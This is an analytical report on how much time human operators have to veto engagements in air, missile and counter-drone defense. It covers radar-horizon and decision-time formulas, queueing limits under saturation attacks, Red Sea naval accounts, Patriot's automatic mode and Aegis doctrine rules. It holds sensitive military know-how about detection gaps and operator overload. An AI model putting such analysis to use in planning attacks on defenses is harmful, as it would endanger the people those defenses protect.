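# Human vetoes in air, missile and counter-drone defense when only seconds remain

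## What a human supervisor of an air defense system does

Air and missile defense means finding attacking aircraft, missiles, rockets and drones and destroying or disabling them before they arrive. An air defense system consists mainly of radars, a command post with computers, launchers or guns, and the interceptors they fire (missiles or shells). Bode and Watts (2021) studied 28 such systems in *Meaning-less Human Control* and counted at least 89 armed forces that use them. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, protects one ship at close range. Patriot, an American missile system carried on trucks, protects an airfield or a city. Both can find a target and fire on it without human action. In that mode, the job of the people at the consoles is to watch the system and stop it if it is about to shoot at the wrong thing.

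Machines took over much of the work because the weapons they have to stop can be very fast, hard to detect or numerous. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then falls along an arc, moving very fast at the end. A cruise missile steers itself under power, sometimes less than 50 meters above the ground. No air target is harder to detect and intercept, according to *FM 3-01* (2020), the U.S. Army's field manual for air and missile defense. A hypersonic missile travels at five times the speed of sound or more and can maneuver on the way. A one-way attack drone is an unmanned aircraft that is itself the weapon. It is usually slow (the smaller military classes normally fly below 250 knots, about 460 kilometers an hour), but its faint radar and heat signatures make it hard to find in time. A swarm is a group of drones that attack together, which a companion manual, *ATP 3-01.8*, treats as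 a separate role.

Any of these may come in a saturation attack, which involves more objects at once than the defense or its crew can handle individually. The U.S. Army also expects mixed attacks, in which ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones arrive from different directions and heights at nearly the same time. A defense that concentrates on one sector leaves the others open to these attacks.

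### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is the sequence from detecting an object to firing on it and assessing the result. Suppose a Patriot battery guarding an airfield detects a fast object flying low over the coast.

The radar scans its sector and registers any echo that stands out from the noise as a detection, whether or not anyone is watching the screen. People influence what it can detect beforehand, when they choose where to set it up and which way to face it. Patriot's radar covers only a sector, so a battery's own radar may never detect an object that comes from behind.

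The computer uses repeated echoes from an object to work out its position, speed and course. The running record of these is called a track, and from then on the crew works with the track, which appears on a display as a symbol with some numbers beside it. A crew member on surveillance duty keeps the display clear, for instance by sorting out cases where one aircraft has two symbols.

Next the software classifies the track by type, based on how the object flies and other sensor measurements, and tries to separate real targets from decoys. An error here matters because the rules for firing are much looser for a track labeled "ballistic missile" than for one labeled "aircraft". The crew can add information the radar lacks, such as intelligence reports or a neighboring unit's air picture. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the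 system, describes this outside context as the human contribution to the first stage of Patriot's decision cycle.

Classification determines what an object is, while identification determines whose it is and leaves more room for human interpretation. The best-known identification tool is identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the defender sends a coded radio query and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies with the right code. Despite its name, IFF can only identify friends. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, or a friend with a broken transponder or outdated codes. Crews therefore combine IFF with physical evidence, such as visual recognition, and procedural evidence, such as whether the aircraft keeps to the route, altitude and time that the airspace plan gives to friendly traffic. The result is a label, and an older Patriot manual (U.S. Army, 2016) provides six: friend,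 true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile.

A force may fire on a labeled object only if the rules of engagement allow it. These orders from higher command set out when a force may fire and at what, and include criteria for calling something hostile. In the U.S. Army's examples, an aircraft may count as hostile if it begins an attack, appears to be in an attack posture, or fails to give the right friendly code. Someone has to judge what counts as an "attack posture", but a ballistic missile needs almost no interpretation because its flight path is distinctive, and the Army generally treats it as hostile.

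The rules also set a weapons control status for a given area and time. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, units may fire only at tracks that they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything that they have not positively identified as friendly. Units may therefore fire at an unknown aircraft under weapons free but not under weapons tight. "Weapons hold", the strictest status, permits fire only in self-defense or on a direct order. In a highly automated system, people enter much of this beforehand as pre-set engagement rules, which define which tracks the software may fire on, where and when.

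The software then estimates where the object is heading and when it will arrive, ranks it against the other tracks and pairs it with a launcher. A person could follow the reasoning for a single track, but nobody could redo the ranking by hand for dozens. In that case, people contribute mainly through the list of places worth defending, which commanders drew up before the battle.

Then, depending on the system's mode, either a crew member authorizes the shot or the system launches on its own. A Patriot crew can still abort the missile in flight, but a gunner cannot abort a Stinger, a small missile that guides itself after launch.

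Last, the crew or the software assesses whether the target is gone, which is among the first steps defenders drop when time is short. If time allows, they shoot, look, and shoot again if they have to. If it does not, they may fire two or more interceptors almost together. In a saturation attack, they may fire one self-guiding missile at a target and switch to the next without checking the result.

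The U.S. Army divides the control of an air battle into five functions: fire control, surveillance, identification, weapons control and information control. In light or moderate fighting, one person may handle both identification and fire control. The authority to fire may lie outside the crew. Patriot crews typically receive the order to engage an aircraft from a higher headquarters, by voice or data link. For short-range weapons against rockets and small drones, the Army delegates the decision to the lowest level, because there is too little time to request approval from above and receive an answer.

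### Approval and veto

An air defense system with an operator "in the loop" fires only if the operator approves, while one with an operator "on the loop" fires unless the operator stops it. Patriot has a mode for each arrangement. A veto is an operator's action to stop an engagement that the system would otherwise carry out.

If the operator freezes or is busy with another track, a system with a human in the loop lets an attacker through, while a system with a human on the loop launches the interceptor, perhaps at a friendly aircraft. A veto can prevent fratricide, which is firing on one's own or allied forces by mistake, only if the operator acts.

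Sources define these categories differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the Pentagon's categories, in which semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected, while the operators of human-supervised weapons can monitor and halt an engagement. Bode and Watts, who use five levels of control, classify even a program that needs human approval before it attacks as "on the loop", whereas Hawley counts it as "in the loop". They argue that the operator only reacts to targets the machine has chosen, and that at machine speed the approval can shrink to a time-restricted veto. That seems to describe practice accurately, because an operator who has three seconds to press "approve", and presses it nearly every time, is in effect only deciding whether to refuse.

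"Autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning either, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a person in the loop, though officials often say it does. The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase broad enough to cover a supervisor with a veto.

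The U.S. Army has several orders that stop a shot. "Hold fire", the emergency order, stops firing and, where the technology allows, keeps missiles already in the air from reaching the target. "Cease fire" halts the firing sequence but lets missiles in flight continue. "Engage hold", which exists only on Patriot and on THAAD (a system against longer-range ballistic missiles), blocks automatic fire on one track. The Army uses it mainly to keep a system from starting a second, redundant engagement of the same target. An operator could therefore get a lot of practice at vetoing without ever judging that a target was the wrong one.

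### What a veto might exercise

Some people argue that automation erodes a skill because operators stop practicing it. Bode and Watts describe the naval gunners of the Second World War, who kept an enemy aircraft in their sights by hand while the Mark 14 gunsight corrected for the distance the aircraft would travel before the shells arrived. A Patriot operator practices neither the aiming nor the correction. Others argue that operators learn a new skill, supervision, in place of the old one. A good supervisor knows what the software does badly, notices when a track looks wrong and steps in at the right moment.

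Hawley gives some reason to treat supervision as a skill in its own right. Early studies of Patriot found its engagement software "brittle", or unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. That left operators to handle those situations, "if they have the time and expertise", in Hawley's words.

Both claims assume that the supervisor still does something that takes skill, but Hawley's condition about time makes that assumption doubtful. An operator with ten minutes can question the track, call headquarters and watch whether the aircraft turns away, but five seconds leaves time for almost none of this. The operator may do little more than react to an alarm. In that case an expert would do no better than a recruit after a morning's training, and there would be no supervisory skill to lose or gain. The long quiet beforehand makes the job harder. After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly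 aircraft in 2003, Michael Vane, the commanding general at Fort Bliss, then the home of the Army's air defense school, asked how to make crews vigilant at the right moment. Hawley quotes him describing the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Bode and Watts are even more pessimistic. They argue that the usual descriptions of the supervisor's role assume that the operator has enough situation awareness (a grasp of what is present, what it means and what will happen next) and knows enough about how the software picks targets to question its choices. They found that operators do not always have both, and they call the resulting role "minimal but impossibly complex". Training might help at least a little if the task is too complex, since people do get better at hard tasks, but a minimal task may leave operators with nothing to improve.

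A person with only a few seconds to veto may or may not be using a skill that practice could build and disuse could weaken. It depends on what the veto is, because pressing the same button can be three quite different acts.

The supervisor's action can be a motor response, in which they hear a tone and press a button as they were drilled to do. This requires knowing the signal and the button, but almost nothing about what is in the sky. Repetition makes the response faster, and a short refresher would presumably restore it after a lapse. An experimenter could identify a motor response by changing the tracks but not the alarm, and checking that the supervisor still acts in the same way.

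A veto can be a trained tactical judgment. The operator sees that the supposed missile is flying too slowly, or is following a route that airliners use, and concludes that the classification is wrong. This judgment depends on the details of the track and on the operator's experience. If supervision is a skill, it should show here, with veterans catching errors that novices miss and allowing sound engagements that nervous novices would stop.

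The operator may instead be making a moral judgment, weighing the people who may be aboard an aircraft against the people on the ground it may be about to attack, and taking responsibility for the choice. To do this, the operator must have some grasp of what is at stake and be able to decide differently because of it. Missiles and drones carry nobody, so moral questions arise mainly when a track has not been clearly identified, when wreckage could fall on people, or when a saturation attack forces a choice about what to leave undefended. Moral deskilling is the worry that people lose the ability to make moral choices when machines take over the practice. It applies here only if operators were already making moral choices in those seconds.

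A single veto can involve recognition, moral judgment and physical action. The operator has to suspect that a target is an airliner before weighing the lives aboard, and then has to press a button to carry out the veto. When time runs short, the operator therefore seems likely to skip the moral judgment first, unless they have made it beforehand.

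## How many seconds an attack leaves for a decision

Whether an operator has time for more than a reflex depends mostly on the slack, the time between a usable track and the last moment a launch can still succeed. Without a track the operator has nothing to judge, and after that last moment it is too late to fire, though some crews can still abort an interceptor in flight. Anyone can estimate the slack roughly from a few distances and speeds, without classified data.

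### From the horizon to the last useful shot

A radar near the ground cannot detect a low-flying missile until the missile comes over the horizon, because radar waves travel almost straight while the Earth curves away beneath them. With heights in meters, the distance in kilometers at which the missile appears is about

horizon = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

The factor 4.12 comes from the Earth's radius, which engineers multiply by 4/3 because the atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downward. RF Essentials, a reference site on radio engineering, calculates a range of 31.8 kilometers for an antenna 30 meters above the sea and a missile at 5 meters. Humid air just above the water can make a low missile appear earlier or later than the formula predicts, and a small missile may return too weak an echo to detect at that distance.

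The other end of the slack depends on where the defenders want to hit the missile. If that point is at range R, the interceptor needs some time to fly there, and the missile keeps coming in the meantime. The launch therefore has to happen while the missile is still at least this far away:

latest launch range = R × (1 + missile speed ÷ interceptor speed)

Forming and classifying the track also takes time. Subtracting that processing time gives

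slack = (detection range − latest launch range) ÷ missile speed − processing time

If a warship's radar is 20 meters above the water, a missile attacking at a height of 5 meters crosses the horizon 27.6 kilometers away. In this example, the crew wants to hit the missile 5 kilometers out with an interceptor that averages 1,000 meters per second. Processing takes an assumed 8 seconds, which will differ between systems.

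If the missile flies at 306 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound, it covers 1.5 kilometers during the interceptor's 5-second flight, so the interceptor must launch by the time the missile is 6.5 kilometers away. The missile takes 69 seconds to reach that point from the horizon, which leaves the crew about 61 seconds to decide after processing. At 850 meters per second, or two and a half times the speed of sound, the interceptor must launch by the time the missile is 9.25 kilometers away. The missile reaches that point in less than 22 seconds, and the crew has about 14 to decide.

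| Part of the missile's flight | At 306 m/s | At 850 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processing | 8 s | 8 s |
| Slack | 61 s | 14 s |
| Interceptor's flight to the 5 km point | 5 s | 5 s |
| From the 5 km point to the ship | 16 s | 6 s |
| Total from horizon to ship | 90 s | 33 s |

The faster missile is less than three times as fast as the slower one, but it leaves the crew less than a quarter as much time to decide. Processing takes 8 seconds in both cases, and the crew has to launch earlier against the faster missile.

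Doubling the interceptor's speed to 2,000 meters per second adds only about 2.5 seconds to the slack against the fast missile, while mounting the radar 10 meters higher adds almost 5. A radar aircraft at 3,000 meters has a horizon of about 235 kilometers for the same missile. If its radar is powerful enough and the ship can use its tracks, the slack grows to more than four minutes. So the 14 seconds result as much from late detection as from the missile's speed.

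Waiting also lets the missile get closer. At 850 meters per second, it travels 4.25 kilometers in 5 seconds, which may leave the crew no time for a second shot. Suppose the ship fires as soon as it has a usable track, when the missile is 20.8 kilometers away. The interceptor meets it 11.3 kilometers out. If it misses, the crew has 2.4 seconds to notice and fire again before the missile passes the 9.25-kilometer mark. If the operator first spends 5 seconds on the track, the meeting point moves in to 9 kilometers, and a miss comes too late for another shot. The crew can get around this by firing two interceptors together, but then it uses two on every target, including those that one would have destroyed. The slower missile travels only 1.5 kilometers in the same 5 seconds, and the crew still has more than half a minute to check the result and shoot again.

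An operator with a veto may not get all of the slack, depending on how soon the software fires and whether anyone can stop the interceptor afterward.

### Do hypersonic missiles leave only seconds?

A missile at two and a half times the speed of sound leaves 14 seconds, and many descriptions of hypersonic weapons suggest that one at five or ten times the speed of sound would leave no time at all. In *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, Tracy and Wright (2021) collected several of these descriptions and checked such claims against the physics. One description warned that the target would not have time to confirm that an attack was under way, "let alone to decide how to respond".

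Tracy and Wright modeled the flight of a boost-glide missile, which a rocket accelerates to very high speed and which then glides without power through the upper atmosphere. They based their model on the HTV-2, an experimental American glider, and relied for its aerodynamics on flight-test analysis such as Acton's in *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons* (2015). Acton had estimated the HTV-2's lift-to-drag ratio at 2.6 and had also used a simpler model to calculate warning times. Tracy and Wright computed the glider's speed, height and surface temperature along its path, and compared it with a ballistic missile on the same rocket.

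For a target 8,100 kilometers away, the glider takes about 10 minutes to begin its glide, with 5,000 kilometers still to go. Drag then slows it steadily. Over such distances it arrives later than a ballistic missile on a flattened path, but somewhat earlier than one on the usual high arc. Its heat also makes it conspicuous from space. A glider that starts at 6 kilometers per second would stay bright enough for America's older warning satellites to detect during the first 19 minutes of its glide, which cover about three quarters of its maximum glide range. The newer satellites could probably follow it for almost the whole glide. By the time it had cooled enough to escape them, it could turn aside by at most 200 kilometers. Tracy and Wright concluded that such weapons are unlikely to meaningfully reduce the time a target has to respond.

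This is good evidence about intercontinental attacks on a country with warning satellites. The figures for the newer satellites are less certain because Tracy and Wright had to use a hypothetical design instead of the real specifications.

Shorter-range weapons leave less time, but usually still minutes. Wright and Tracy's *Hypersonic Weapons* examines missiles that fly at 5 to 12 times the speed of sound over distances of up to a few thousand kilometers. One American design, the ARRW, was meant to cover about 1,600 kilometers at an average of 6.5 to 8 times the speed of sound, which would take 11 to 14 minutes. Russia's ship-launched Zircon cruise missile reportedly reaches 6 to 8 times the speed of sound, so it would cover 400 kilometers in roughly three minutes.

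These missiles also have to fly high, because the dense air near the ground would slow and heat them too much. Wright and Tracy calculate that a typical glider cruises at an altitude of 28 kilometers when flying at five times the speed of sound, and 38 kilometers at ten times. Tracy and Wright put the limit at which ground radars can see gliders at a few hundred kilometers. The horizon formula gives about 700 kilometers for the warship's radar and a glider at 28 kilometers, which is too far because the formula's correction for the bending of radar waves holds only in the lower atmosphere.

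Suppose a radar detects the glider at 300 kilometers and the intercept happens at 20 kilometers, with the same interceptor and processing time as in the earlier example. A glider at five times the speed of sound leaves more than two and a half minutes of slack. A glider at ten times the speed of sound leaves about 62 seconds, almost exactly as much as the subsonic missile that came over the horizon at 27.6 kilometers, because the glider is ten times as fast but the radar detects it more than ten times as far away.

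Defenders have only seconds to decide, or no time at all, if they rely on a shorter-range radar and nobody warns them. With detection at 100 kilometers, the slower glider leaves about 25 seconds, while the faster one passes the latest launch range before the computer finishes processing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Hypersonic Missiles’ Greatest Strength Also Makes Them Vulnerable* reports a similar concern from Dahlgren, who wrote a study of missile-tracking sensors for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. New hypersonic missiles could fly below the horizons of radars on land and at sea, which is one reason the American military is spending billions of dollars on tracking satellites.

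Early warning doesn't let the crew fire early. The systems that can reach a glider in the atmosphere, such as Patriot, engage it late and at short range. According to Wright and Tracy, THAAD cannot intercept anything below about 40 kilometers, which rules out gliders slower than about ten times the speed of sound, and the longest-range American interceptors need targets above about 100 kilometers. A crew might therefore have ten minutes' warning but be able to fire only in the last one. The wait still gives commanders valuable time to judge whether the attack is real, warn friendly aircraft to leave the area and decide what to protect first. The main decisions left for the end are when to shoot and with what, and a computer makes those better than a person does.

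A slow drone can leave less time for a decision than a hypersonic missile. Suppose a gun has to hit a drone 500 meters away with shells that average 1,000 meters per second, and processing again takes 8 seconds. A drone flying at 50 meters per second (180 kilometers an hour) leaves about 80 seconds if the radar detects it at 5 kilometers, but only 1.5 seconds if it first appears at 1 kilometer, perhaps from behind a hill or among buildings. Each kilometer of lost detection range shortens the decision time by 20 seconds, compared with little more than a second for the 850-meter-per-second missile.

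Drones are also getting faster. According to ABC News' *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks* (2026), Ukraine's air force counted 158 Russian drones on the night of November 15, 2026, and 77 of them had jet engines. If a drone flies at 130 meters per second and the radar detects it at 2 kilometers, the gun crew has 3 seconds to decide, compared with 21 seconds for the slower drone detected at the same distance.

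### What naval officers reported from the Red Sea

Several officers who have commanded American and British warships in the Red Sea since late 2023 have said publicly how long their crews had to decide. The Houthis, a militia that controls much of Yemen, began attacking merchant ships at that time. Their weapons included anti-ship ballistic missiles, which nobody had fired in combat before.

Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, deputy commander of American forces in the Middle East, told *60 Minutes* in February 2024 that Houthi anti-ship ballistic missiles travel at about five times the speed of sound. He said the captain of a destroyer under attack "has about 9 to 15 seconds to make a decision". In the same broadcast, Commander Justin Smith of the USS Mason said that the ship detects the missiles one to two minutes out, which gives the captain those 9 to 15 seconds (Rev, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy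 Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*). *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024) reports that Commander Jeremy Robertson of the Carney, after returning home in May 2024, put the whole process at nine to 20 seconds "from start to finish".

The officers recalled that one or two minutes of detection left 15 seconds for a decision, and the slack formula gives much the same result. At Cooper's figure of about 3,000 miles an hour, a missile one minute away is 80 kilometers off. If the ship is to hit it at 20 kilometers, with the same assumed interceptor and processing time as before, the slack is 17 seconds. With two minutes' notice, it is 77 seconds. The officers' numbers fit the short end of that range, but they are recollections from interviews, and it isn't clear that everyone started the clock at the same moment.

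The crew of the British destroyer HMS Diamond had longer. They had two minutes to react after someone shouted "fireball", the code word for a missile launch, according to the BBC's *On board HMS Diamond as it faces Houthi attacks*, whose reporters sailed with the ship. In the Royal Navy's *HMS Diamond shoots down a Houthi missile* (2024), the captain, Commander Peter Evans, later praised the crew for reacting "in a split second" when Diamond shot down a missile in April 2024, but congratulation in a press release is weak evidence about timing. The two minutes probably start at the launch alert, and the Americans left much of that time out of their count.

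We learn more from how the crews used the time than from how much they had. Robertson said the Carney's crew asked whether the missile was coming toward the ship, whether it was close enough to engage, and whether any sailors were out on deck, where the ship's own launch could hurt them. These are factual questions that a practiced team can answer quickly. Robertson did not mention asking whether the object was really hostile. A ballistic missile rising out of Yemen leaves little doubt about that, which must have saved a lot of time.

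BBC reporters aboard Diamond watched the crew track four ballistic missiles in one night and another two days later. None directly threatened the ship, and the crew lowered its alert level without firing. This decision not to fire at real missiles is the closest thing to a veto in these accounts. The crew reached it by following the missiles' paths for a while, which a captain with nine seconds could not have done.

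Another American destroyer had the least time when it used its Phalanx gun against a cruise missile a mile away. If the missile was flying at close to the speed of sound, it was about five seconds from impact.

### One operator, many tracks

So far the operator has faced only one missile. In a saturation attack, the operator has to divide the available time among many.

Suppose 24 tracks appear within 60 seconds and each needs 5 seconds of review (also an assumed figure, and perhaps an optimistic one). Reviewing them all would take 120 seconds, so a single operator who never pauses gets through only 12 in that minute. The other 12 attackers meet no defense if the operator is in the loop, whereas a system with an operator on the loop engages them without any human having looked at them.

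For an attack that goes on for some time, one operator can keep up only if

arrival rate × review time < 1

In the example, 0.4 tracks arrive per second and each takes one person 5 seconds, so the workload is 0.4 × 5 = 2, twice what one person can handle. Whenever this product is above 1, the backlog grows for as long as the attack lasts.

Staying below 1 isn't enough to be safe, though, because tracks don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and every review takes the same time, queueing theory gives the average wait before a review begins:

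average wait = load × review time ÷ (2 × (1 − load))

where the load is the arrival rate times the review time. Say a track appears every 6.25 seconds on average. The load is 0.8, which sounds manageable, but the average track waits 10 seconds for the operator and then needs 5 seconds of review. That makes 15 seconds, and the fast missile in the first example left only 14. The operator would keep up with the attack as a whole and still be too late for many of the individual missiles.

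Adding operators helps, within limits. Two could just keep up with the 24 tracks if the tracks arrived evenly and neither operator ever paused, which won't happen. Three would each be busy about two thirds of the time. This assumes that all the operators work from one shared list. If each watches a separate sector and the whole attack comes from the north, one operator still has 24 tracks while the others wait. With a shared list, though, two operators may review the same track, or each may assume that the other has dealt with it.

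The operator can also review tracks in groups. If the display combines the 24 tracks into six groups of four that fly close together at the same speed, and each group takes 8 seconds, one person can review them all in 48 seconds. But the operator is then judging whether each group as a whole looks hostile, and could easily miss a friendly drone flying home in the middle of an enemy swarm. Whoever wrote the grouping software also strongly influences the outcome, because the software determines which tracks the operator judges together.

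A related method is to have the software decide the clear cases and show the operator only the doubtful ones. If six of the 24 are doubtful, the operator needs 30 seconds to review them. This works as long as the software flags the cases it is likely to get wrong. If it misclassified an aircraft as a missile with high confidence, the operator would never see that case.

### How large the attacks have become

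Attacks in Ukraine and the Gulf now involve far more than 24 objects. One Russian attack in July 2025 included a record 728 attack drones and decoys, along with 13 missiles, according to the Ukrainian air force's count in Shepparton News' *Russia attacks Ukraine with record number of drones*. Most of the objects are drones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports about 5,300 Shahed-type drones (the Iranian-designed one-way attack drone that Russia uses most) and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles in October 2025, or nearly 24 drones for every missile.

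The number of drones launched in a single day kept rising in 2026. On March 24, Russia launched 948 drones and 34 missiles at Ukraine in 24 hours, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia launches record 948 drones at Ukraine in 24 hours* (2026). Ukraine has since launched larger attacks. Meduza's *Ukraine sends 992 drones at Russia in a single day* (2026) described a June attack that broke both sides' records. The figure reached 1,254 on October 29, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ukraine unleashes record drone barrage on Russia, damages Crimea bridge*, and 1,336 on the night of November 15. The Ukrainian totals come from Russia's defense ministry, which has an interest in making its air defenses look busy and successful. The ministry counts only the drones it says its forces intercepted, as Meduza points out, so the real totals could be higher.

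In the Gulf, the share of ballistic missiles was much larger. When Iran retaliated against the United Arab Emirates on February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, the Emirati defense ministry detected 137 ballistic missiles and 209 drones, according to Binnie (2026) in *Iran conflict 2026*. By April 7, the ministry's totals had reached 520 ballistic missiles, 26 cruise missiles and 2,221 drones, according to Aletihad's *UAE air defence systems successfully intercept one ballistic missile, 11 UAVs* (2026). About a quarter of the ballistic missiles had come on the first day. The pace later slowed considerably, with eight ballistic missiles, four cruise missiles and 36 drones on March 31, according to Janes (2026).

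These daily totals don't rule out human review of each target. Of the 948 drones in the March attack, 556 came between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., an average of one every 58 seconds across all of Ukraine. If each review took 5 seconds, one operator who could see the whole country would have been busy for less than a tenth of that time.

The time a crew has for each decision depends on how many tracks reach it in the same minute, which the published totals don't include. Attackers try to bunch their weapons together. Russia launched 659 drones, 25 cruise missiles and 19 ballistic missiles in two waves within 24 hours, according to Hromadske's *Russia launches 703 drones and missiles in two-wave attack on Ukraine*. Even a small attack can overload a crew if it comes all at once. HMS Diamond and the ships around it faced 18 drones on January 9, 2024, in what a sailor on duty called a "big swarm attack,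 which escalated very quickly". If all 18 had needed a 5-second review in the same minute, one operator would have fallen behind. By contrast, the USS Laboon and supporting fighter jets shot down 17 drones and missiles over 10 hours in December 2023, according to Nieberg, and at that rate there was plenty of time for each one.

Defense in depth can also reduce the number of drones that reach the last crew. Moscow's mayor said that about 600 of the drones in the November attack were heading for the city, and that Russian forces shot down 191 on the approach and most of the others much farther away. If so, the crews close to Moscow faced about a third of the original number. Russia's aviation agency also restricted flights at two of the city's four international airports, which leaves fewer airliners that a crew could shoot down by mistake.

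### Manual steps and the case for acting first

Counter-drone crews often have more to do than review a track. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements*, Grigoraș and Mușat of Romania's Land Forces Academy write that operators of current systems carry out every step after detection by hand. Operators analyze each radar track, decide whether it warrants an engagement, choose a weapon (such as a missile, a gun or a jammer) and activate it separately for each target. Then they check whether it worked and, if it didn't, try something else. Meanwhile, they have to monitor friendly aircraft in the area. According to Grigoraș and Mușat, this is true even of the U.S. Army's Forward Area Air Defense command system, which they count among the most advanced.

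They don't give timings, but rough figures show how much the extra steps matter. If identifying a drone takes 5 seconds, choosing a weapon takes 5, and firing and checking the result takes 10, each drone occupies the operator for 20 seconds. One person can then handle three drones a minute, and the 24-track attack would need eight people.

Grigoraș and Mușat would leave the final say on identification to humans, with help from AI, and automate what follows. Once an operator had confirmed a track as hostile, the system would choose the weapon, fire and keep trying until the drone was gone. On the rough figures above, that raises one operator's capacity from three drones a minute to 12, still only half of what the example requires. Identification remains the bottleneck, and it is the step they least want to hand over. They also describe the automated part as "completely free of human error",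 which is too strong. If an operator wrongly confirms a friendly drone as hostile, the system will keep attacking it until it is gone.

In August 2025, Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* reported that Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, then head of the U.S. Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, wanted future defenses to be accurate and trustworthy enough to destroy drones and missiles without involving a human. He wanted a system that would distinguish threats from harmless objects, positively identify them and "auto-select the right interceptor". "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," Gainey said. He expected that enemy swarms would soon be large enough to overwhelm current defenses.

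The phrase "act first, ask later" comes from the headline, and Gainey's quoted words are more cautious. A system can select an interceptor by itself and still wait for approval, or give an operator a few seconds to object. But the arithmetic supports the worry that a strict approval rule would let some attackers through. Defense One cited Phalanx as a precedent but added that a ship in open water has relatively little around it to hit by mistake. That is much less true of a counter-drone gun near a city or an airport.

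Gainey thought that more sensors, intelligence and people mattered even more than autonomy. In the earlier formulas, sensors lengthen the slack and people shorten the queue. Against slow drones, sensors look like the better choice, because each extra kilometer of detection range gives the crew another 20 seconds. People are harder to add, because an attacker can surely buy drones faster than an army can train operators to review them, given the price of about $10,000 that the *60 Minutes* broadcast reported for a Houthi drone. Some automatic firing therefore seems hard to avoid in the largest attacks, but the case for it is much weaker on the many days when only a few dozen drones arrive over several hours.

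## How a veto works in fielded systems

Physics sets the slack, but the people who design and configure a system determine how much of it the operator gets. Software that fires as soon as it has a usable track leaves no time for a veto before launch. Software that announces a planned shot and then waits gives the operator the length of the wait. If the crew can also abort the interceptor in flight,

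veto window = delay before launch + interceptor's flight time

The warship in the earlier example had 14 seconds of slack against a missile flying at 850 meters per second. If its software waits until the last useful moment to fire, the operator has those 14 seconds plus the interceptor's 5 seconds of flight, or 19 in all. If it fires at once, the interceptor meets the missile farther out, after about 11 seconds, and the operator has those 11 seconds to abort. Firing at once shortens the operator's window by 8 seconds but preserves the chance of a second shot. If the interceptor cannot be aborted in flight, firing at once cuts the window from 14 seconds to zero. Each abort uses up an interceptor, and the order has to reach the interceptor before it hits the missile.

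Fielded systems differ in what starts an engagement, what the operator sees, what happens if the operator does nothing, and whether anyone can stop the shot after launch.

### Patriot's two modes

Patriot's semi-automatic mode keeps the operator in the loop. Hawley considers this mode only slightly more automated than Hawk, an older American missile system. The automatic mode puts the operator on the loop, so Patriot fires if nobody acts. In either mode, the crew can abort the missile in flight.

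A separate setting controls whether the computer or the crew identifies tracks. A crew might therefore approve every shot while the software decides which tracks to label hostile. That weakens the approval, because an operator who accepts the label has little reason to refuse.

Patriot's automatic mode apparently came from Safeguard, the first operational American defense against ballistic missiles, deployed briefly in the 1970s. An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that Patriot's engagement logic was adapted from Safeguard's. Once people gave approval, Safeguard's computer ran most of the battle. That was reasonable for a system meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space, because there are no airliners at that altitude and a missed warhead could destroy a city. Patriot works lower down, in crowded air, where a classification error is much more likely. This account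 of the mode's origin relies on one engineer, but Hawley's objection to using the mode at low altitude doesn't depend on it.

When Patriot entered service in 1984, official guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. According to Hawley, the Army included the mode because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. Crews then used it in 1991 against Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles. Hawley accepts that such engagements need more automation than semi-automatic mode provides, because they involve too many steps for a person to take part in each one in the time available.

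Hawley mainly objects that automatic mode is "mostly an all-or-none operating mode". It has few "decision leverage points", where operators can influence the engagement logic while it is running. An operator might trust the software with steeply falling objects but not with anything near an air route, and would want a setting between full automation and approving every shot.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, after a Patriot battery shot down a British aircraft, commanders improvised a way to veto launches. They had units put their launchers on standby while leaving the engagement mode on automatic. The computer could then do everything except launch, which gave officers a chance to check the target again. But if the computer already had a target, returning the launchers to ready made the first available launcher fire, so an officer who meant only to prepare for a shot could fire one by accident.

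The Army later changed its rules for using the modes. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that, under the Army's air and missile defense manual, crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of friendly fire. Against ballistic missiles and radar-homing (anti-radiation) missiles, operators can choose either mode but typically use automatic mode.

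A low, supersonic cruise missile can leave as little as 14 seconds and still requires approval, so speed alone doesn't explain this division. The Army seems to have paid at least as much attention to how easily the software might confuse a target with a friendly aircraft. The rule also depends on the computer's classification, even though it is supposed to guard against errors in that classification. If the computer labels an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, as happened in 2003, the system may fire on it without approval.

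### Aegis and its pre-set rules

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, gives crews finer control over what the software may do. In *Trust in the Machine* (2019), Montgomery, a U.S. Navy commander, explains that crews write "doctrine statements", if-then rules about the objects the system tracks. The conditions can include an object's range, bearing, altitude, course and speed, whether it is approaching, and whether it returns a friendly IFF code. Before a deployment, the crew collects the characteristics of the weapons it is likely to meet and writes rules to match. The crew should revise these rules when the ship moves to another region.

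A simple rule might cover any object approaching at an altitude below 30 meters and a speed above 250 meters per second that gives no friendly reply. It would not match an airliner at cruising altitude or a helicopter, which is too slow, but it would match a friendly jet flying low with a broken transponder. The crew can consider that case for hours before the ship sails, but the rule will treat the jet as a missile unless someone has added a condition to exclude it or intervenes at the time.

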